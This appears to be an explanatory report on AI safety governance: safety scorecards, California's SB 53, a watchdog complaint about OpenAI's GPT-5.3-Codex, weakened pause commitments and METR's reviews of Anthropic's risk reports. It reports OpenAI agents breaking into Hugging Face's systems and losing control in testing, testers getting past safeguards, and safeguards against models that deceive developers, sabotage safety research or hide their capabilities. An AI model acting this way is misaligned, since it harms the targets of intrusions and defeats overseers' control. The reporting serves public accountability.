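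| Company | Average score | Full policy public? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | No |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Yes |
| Meta | 4.7 | No |
| xAI | 1.0 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | 0.5 | No |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0 | No |

Google DeepMind scored higher than OpenAI without publishing its policy, because the institute also gives credit for survey answers. A separate indicator covers publication, but a company can still get much of the credit by answering questions about a document that outsiders can't read. Survey answers are a poor substitute for publication, because asking whether a policy forbids retaliation would not necessarily have revealed the clauses that embarrassed OpenAI.

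The detailed scores show what companies could learn from each other. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Anthropic got no points for either, but it lets investigators and anonymous whistleblowers write to each other securely, for which OpenAI got none. No company in the index got any points for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works. Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen publish yearly figures on whistleblowing, so the standard is achievable.

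A company with a decent policy can also still treat people badly. Meta has been enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute's reviewers held this against Meta despite its fairly good score for the policy itself.

### Who the reviewers are

An obvious objection to the index is that most of the reviewers the institute chose already worry about advanced AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* makes this point about three of the seven: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal. On the website of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Krueger calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

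Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, one of the three groups behind SB 53. The index includes an indicator on how companies respond to proposed safety laws, and reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Revanur may not have graded the domain containing that indicator, but readers cannot check because the grades are confidential. The institute could easily publish which reviewer graded which domain while keeping the grades secret.

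The reviewers' views probably affect the level of the grades more than the order of the companies. Someone who thinks that no company has a credible plan for controlling superhuman AI will give every company a low grade for existential safety, as the panel did. A less worried panel might have given Anthropic a B+ overall, but it would have struggled to rank DeepSeek above Anthropic, because DeepSeek has published no risk evaluation policy and did not answer the survey. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also ranked Anthropic highly, but this is only modest support for the index's ranking, because both organisations have similar concerns and the index borrows from their work.

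A sceptic could still reasonably reject the existential safety grades. Some reviewers criticised Anthropic and others for relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". But many researchers consider interpretability one of the more promising approaches to safety. A company that gets a D+ partly for relying on it has lost those marks over a scientific disagreement rather than for secrecy or a broken promise.

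### An institute that grades and campaigns

The institute is also a campaign group. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) lists Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the rapper will.i.am among the signatories.

Two months later, the institute made support for this statement an indicator in the index. So companies can now improve their grade for information sharing by endorsing the institute's statement and answering its survey. Neither has much to do with whether a company tells the public about its risks. A company might refuse to sign because it disagrees with a ban, but the evidence sheets present signing as a mark of responsibility.

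The statement doesn't seem to have mattered much. No leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed it, yet these companies got the three highest grades for information sharing. Z.ai's chief executive had signed, and the company got a D. But the indicator makes the index look less neutral, for almost no benefit.

### Public documents and unverified answers

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the limits of its evidence. As with the earlier scorecards, a low grade may reflect secrecy rather than bad practice. The institute can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It leaves out spending on securing model weights because companies rarely disclose it. It also acknowledges that safety culture is hard to observe, that reviewers' backgrounds influence their judgements, and that benchmarks probably understate the harm models already do.

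These limits affect Anthropic and OpenAI as well as the lowest-ranked companies. In July 2025, one reviewer complained that safety reports seldom explain how a test relates to the danger it is supposed to measure. A company could therefore publish many pages of results and get a good grade without showing that its model is safe.

The evidence also contains some mistakes. Google DeepMind answered in 2026 that it had fully implemented its risk evaluation policy, but the sheet on the Seoul commitments lists implementation as still "in progress". The published survey also puts Google DeepMind's answer about late changes to Gemini in OpenAI's column, where it makes no sense. Neither mistake would have changed a grade by much. But the reviewers had to review 37 indicators for nine companies, and they presumably relied on the sheets more often than they checked the original documents.

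### Mistral's complaint about open models

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that release their models' weights. It argued that its customers decide how to adapt the models and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One assesses whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, but anyone who has the weights can remove them this way. In July 2025, reviewers criticised Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek for releasing weights, but acknowledged that running a model on one's own computer gives the best privacy. In December, the institute advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. Meta had the same problem in the British review of 2023.

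Openness explains only a small part of Mistral's grade. A company that releases its models' weights can still answer a survey and publish its whistleblowing policy. It can also publish a risk evaluation policy, which Mistral had promised to do at Seoul. Z.ai had also released its models' weights, but it scored 0.88 overall to Mistral's 0.33. If Mistral believes that independent scrutiny makes open models safer, it could publish the tests it runs on them.

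### Does the index change anything inside companies?

Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the institute, told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he pointed out that more than half the companies now take part, whereas there was little or no interest at first. He thought this showed that companies care.

Answering the survey's 34 questions takes staff time and often a lawyer's, which suggests that some companies care about their grades. Meta ignored two surveys in a row before it answered one. But participation had stopped growing by the time Tegmark made the claim. Five companies answered in each of the two latest editions, and the share fell from 63% to 56% because the institute had added Mistral. One of the early participants had also dropped out.

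Tegmark had given Kulp a more specific example in December 2025, when he cited Google's transparency about its whistleblowing policy as an improvement. Google DeepMind had described the policy in the survey. Seven months later it still had not published the policy, and in the 2026 survey it reported no changes and skipped the section.

Tegmark may know of conversations that companies would not want him to repeat. Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is better evidence for his claim than the number of survey responses, because the institute had asked for the policy and Anthropic had promised it before publishing it. A company could support the claim by saying publicly that it changed a test, a threshold or a release because of the index, but Tegmark cited no such case.

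## Watchdog complaints once publication became law

Companies can ignore a low grade from the Future of Life Institute, and several have. But since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to sue large developers that break their own risk evaluation policies, which nobody could enforce before. Less than six weeks later, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the act.

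### What the state can enforce

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalises a company for not publishing or submitting a required document, making a false or misleading statement, not reporting a safety incident, or not following its own policy. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, so a watchdog that finds a breach can do little more than publicise it and hope that he acts.

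In AGORA's copy of the act, a company may escape liability for a false statement if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The act has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its own policy because it sincerely misread it, though a court would still have to decide what the policy meant.

Advocacy groups had more to do with SB 53 than with most of the documents companies published voluntarily. Encode and two other groups sponsored the bill. Its registered supporters also included The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), so some of the people grading companies' voluntary policies were also lobbying to make those policies compulsory. The bill was also meant to carry out the recommendations of a working group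 of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom set up after vetoing a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Anthropic supported SB 53 too.

Legislators also narrowed it considerably to meet objections:

| Provision | Earlier version of the bill | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Annual revenue at which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
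| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries for a state agency |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |

The loss of the audits probably matters most. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and has to rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Dropping protection for contractors who report problems makes this worse, because the outside testers a company hires may see problems that the public can't.

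Business groups still thought the penalty was too high. They objected that a company could pay $1 million for a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, thinks $1 million is far too little to deter a company like OpenAI, which investors valued at $730 billion. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A company of this size has more to fear from the publicity of a lawsuit and from having to hand over internal documents than from the fine.

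### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rated it "High" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to get that rating. The rating is for models that remove obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by attacking a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish without help. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule it out and applied the rating as a precaution.

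To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute found a way around in about ten hours, but The Midas Project's complaint did not concern these safeguards.

According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's risk evaluation policy, the Preparedness Framework, also requires safeguards meant to stop a model that is good at hacking from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. These safeguards matter even before a model's release, because OpenAI's staff use new models inside the company, where such a model might be able to disable the controls on it. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had given the model a High rating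 and released it without these safeguards.

OpenAI came close to confirming the facts. It had started monitoring its models' work inside the company about five months earlier, but the system reviewed that work only after it was done. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a "Safeguards Report" on internal use, the report it uses to judge whether its protections are adequate.

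OpenAI said it didn't need the safeguards. In a note in the safety report, it wrote that it had "recently realized" its policy was ambiguous and could give the impression that every High model required them when used internally. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

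Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and wrote that the policy "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also concluded that it was not ambiguous, according to Gallagher. Calvin is hardly neutral, since Encode sponsored SB 53 and had its own dispute with OpenAI. But OpenAI strengthened the critics' case by conceding in its note that people could read the policy as The Midas Project did. OpenAI's own interpretation therefore depends on an intention that it had not written down clearly.

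OpenAI's interpretation also requires it to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company had no robust test for this, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. According to the safety report, experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave the new model difficult hacking tasks, and it was still finding new results after tens of hours. This makes long-range autonomy harder to rule out, but doesn't establish it, because the experts may have guided the model.

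OpenAI was inconsistent about uncertainty. It treated the model as High capability in hacking because it could not rule that out, but it did not do the same for autonomy, where its tests were poorer. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the policy. In its favour, OpenAI said its monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave, and it published the weaknesses that its critics later used.

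OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by rewriting the ambiguous passage before it released the model, since SB 53 lets a developer change its policy if it justifies the change. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". If the law had included the 60-day grace period that business groups wanted, OpenAI might have been able to fix the wording after the complaint without paying a penalty.

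### What the Attorney General did

In February, a representative of Attorney General Rob Bonta told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint since.

An actual hack in July 2026 had a much clearer effect. OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. His office was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California's laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Around the same time, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026).

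Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). It wants damages and a court order to stop the risky activities. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson said OpenAI took the problem seriously and had been working constructively with the state.

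The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to passages of the suit quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. If so, even an Attorney General with legal powers got little more from a reluctant company than a member of the public could have found.

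Barmann names public nuisance and unfair competition as the grounds for the suit, and neither he nor Johnson mentions SB 53 or the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 is not well suited to the hack. Most of the incidents companies must report under the act involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, so a company might not have to report a break-in that caused none of these. Breaking a risk evaluation policy is a separate violation, but proving it would reopen the argument over what the policy means.

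The February complaint looks more serious after the summer's hacks, because it was about inadequate protection against OpenAI's own models. But the missing safeguards might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which took place five months later in a testing environment. Calvin told Mission Local that SB 1047 might have helped prevent such incidents by leading to compulsory audits. That is possible, but an audit would have prevented the attack only if the auditor had noticed the flaw in the testing environment and OpenAI had fixed it.

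### Anthropic's two policies

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it told the committee that the bill would formalise what the company and many of its competitors already did. It gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example and said the bill's requirements included public accountability for the commitments in such policies. It also warned that, without the bill, companies might have growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete.

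Anthropic complied with the act through its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The state can enforce this framework but not the document that contains Anthropic's detailed promises.

This is The Midas Project's account, and the arrangement is probably legal. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to thresholds and safeguards, but doesn't specify how detailed or strict they must be. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a voluntary policy lets it set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one. Still, any legislators who read its letter had good reason to expect the Responsible Scaling Policy to become binding.

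In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pause commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who had defended conditional pauses in 2023 and helped design the original policy, wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe this had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave TIME the more familiar reason of competition.

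Karnofsky's point about pressure also applies to OpenAI, which had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy when finding that it did would have required safeguards the company didn't have. Outsiders can't tell whether this influenced its judgement. If the pressure is as strong as Karnofsky says, removing the pause makes it easier for a company to be honest about what its models can do, but it also removes the main consequence that an honest assessment was supposed to trigger. The critics would rather keep the pause and have someone other than the company assess the models.

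Some critics had expected the change. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that scaling policies on their own "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that even a company founded for safety needs money and computing power from investors and suppliers, who won't tolerate promises that get in the way of returns. Gallagher agrees with much of this, and thinks the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Kaplan's own explanation is similar, but Gallagher concludes that all companies should face the same rules.

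The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to bring back the pause commitment and replace its descriptive thresholds with numerical ones linked to risk. It also praised the company for committing to third-party audits, which SB 53 does not require.

Using the Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with SB 53 would probably not have saved the pause commitment. Anthropic could still have weakened the policy as long as it published its reasons, and it published them anyway.

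### Weaker promises at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

According to Axios, the institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, let the company continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, and release it only if the risk was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor.

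Google DeepMind made a smaller wording change with much the same effect. In its first policy, from May 2024, the company said it would put a model on hold or take other precautions if the model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. By February 2025, the company said its response "may" involve a hold.

It is harder to judge how far Meta retreated, because Axios reports the reviewers' conclusion but not the wording that changed. Meta's first policy, from February 2025, promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk.

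OpenAI and Google DeepMind made these changes months before California's governor signed SB 53, so fear of a fine is unlikely to explain them. Competition is a better explanation, especially since OpenAI wrote it into its policy.

### Does a duty to publish lead companies to promise less?

SB 53 gives companies an incentive to be vague, and Anthropic's thin compliance document and xAI's removal of its numerical limits are both consistent with that incentive. OpenAI also promised to state its narrower reading explicitly in future versions of its policy, which would give a watchdog fewer grounds for complaint.

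But the law isn't responsible for everything companies have withdrawn. Anthropic had already moved its legal obligations into a different document when it dropped the pause commitment, so keeping the commitment would not have exposed it to a fine. xAI kept its limits when it first adapted its policy to SB 53 and removed them only when it rewrote the policy to match the European Union's code.

The most likely explanation is that competition was the main reason companies weakened their pause commitments, and that the law has mainly made them careful about what they put in the document that binds them. Anthropic had predicted that SB 53 would protect safety programmes from competition by holding every large company to the same standard, but each company still sets its own, so it can fully comply while promising less than its rivals. The evidence covers only a handful of companies over less than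 a year, though, and nobody knows what they would have written without the law.

### Who should write the standards?

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who worked in the White House in 2025, thinks the act's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength. He argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best, so people who understand the technology should take the lead. What happened to some numerical limits supports his argument. If California had written xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty into law, for example, companies would now have to pass a test that reveals little about whether a model is dangerous.

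Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards but doesn't think the companies should either. Her model is American accounting, where a non-profit board of experts writes the rules that public companies use for their accounts and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private organisations to work out how to achieve them.

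Gallagher believes audits alone would not be enough. Anthropic's compliance framework requires so little that an auditor would probably find the company had followed it.

The comparison with accounting has a weakness. Accountants mostly measure things that have already happened, using methods that took generations to develop, whereas OpenAI has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. A standards board would have the same difficulty. Competing private regulators might also attract customers by being lenient, which is presumably why Hadfield and Clark want the government to license them.

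An independent body could still have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex by settling, before the release, what one passage of OpenAI's policy required. OpenAI and its critics disagreed partly about science and partly about that passage, which could have been interpreted without a new test. OpenAI interpreted the policy itself, and only a court could overrule it afterwards.

SB 53 requires a company's policy to describe how it takes account of national and international standards and the industry's best practices. A good set of standards could therefore influence these policies without a new law, although companies would not have to adopt them. In March 2026, however, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws and did not propose a federal requirement for risk evaluation policies. By November, Congress was considering a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic but had not passed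 it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Until an independent body exists, small non-profits do most of the checking, and in 2025 several of them found that criticising OpenAI could be expensive. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI over its conversion into a more conventional company, and OpenAI used the case to subpoena outside groups that had opposed the conversion, including Encode and The Midas Project.

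Calvin wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He received it while Encode was campaigning for SB 53, and he accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Johnston wrote that his subpoena covered practically everything The Midas Project had about OpenAI's governance and investors, as well as the names of the journalists and congressional offices it had talked to.

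Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Calvin said that Musk had not funded Encode.

OpenAI's explanation is partly reasonable. A company may want to know whether a competitor is funding a campaign against it, and Encode had chosen to take part in the case. But OpenAI didn't need a list of the journalists a group had spoken to in order to ask about its funding, and the explanation is weaker for The Midas Project, which does not seem to have taken part in the case. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the situation "doesn't seem great".

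The subpoenas did not stop either group. SB 53 became law, and four months after Johnston described his subpoena, The Midas Project made its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. There is no way to know whether the subpoenas kept other groups from speaking up. Answering one can take a non-profit with one or two employees weeks, even if it has nothing to hide, and OpenAI can afford to send many.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

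When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models. METR, whose 2023 proposal helped start this kind of policy, has since reviewed parts of those reports with access to nonpublic material.

On 20 October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's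 monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

Neither a reader of the published report nor anyone compiling the scorecards could have discovered this last point. That is the best argument for reviews by people with confidential access.

In November, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. A separate METR review concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic stated in a filing for prospective investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what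 it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have prompted the statement, but Anthropic also had a strong legal reason to be accurate in such a filing.

The arrangement still depends on Anthropic's cooperation. The company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR can publish a critical review but cannot make Anthropic stop, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop voluntarily.

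### A lawsuit to halt development

Some campaigners have given up on disclosure as the goal. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which now includes xAI. The plaintiffs want a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

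The groups can't sue under SB 53, and the act wouldn't give them what they want, because a company that publishes and follows a policy may keep building. They rely instead on California's laws against unfair business practices, as Bonta did four days later. As evidence, they cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

The plaintiffs are making unusual use of what companies have published about risk. Campaigners wanted companies to describe the dangers so that the public could hold them to their promises, but the plaintiffs use those descriptions to argue that no promise is good enough. If they succeed, executives will have a new reason to say less about the dangers. The plaintiffs' case is difficult, partly because California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs, but not the Attorney General, to show that they lost money or property.
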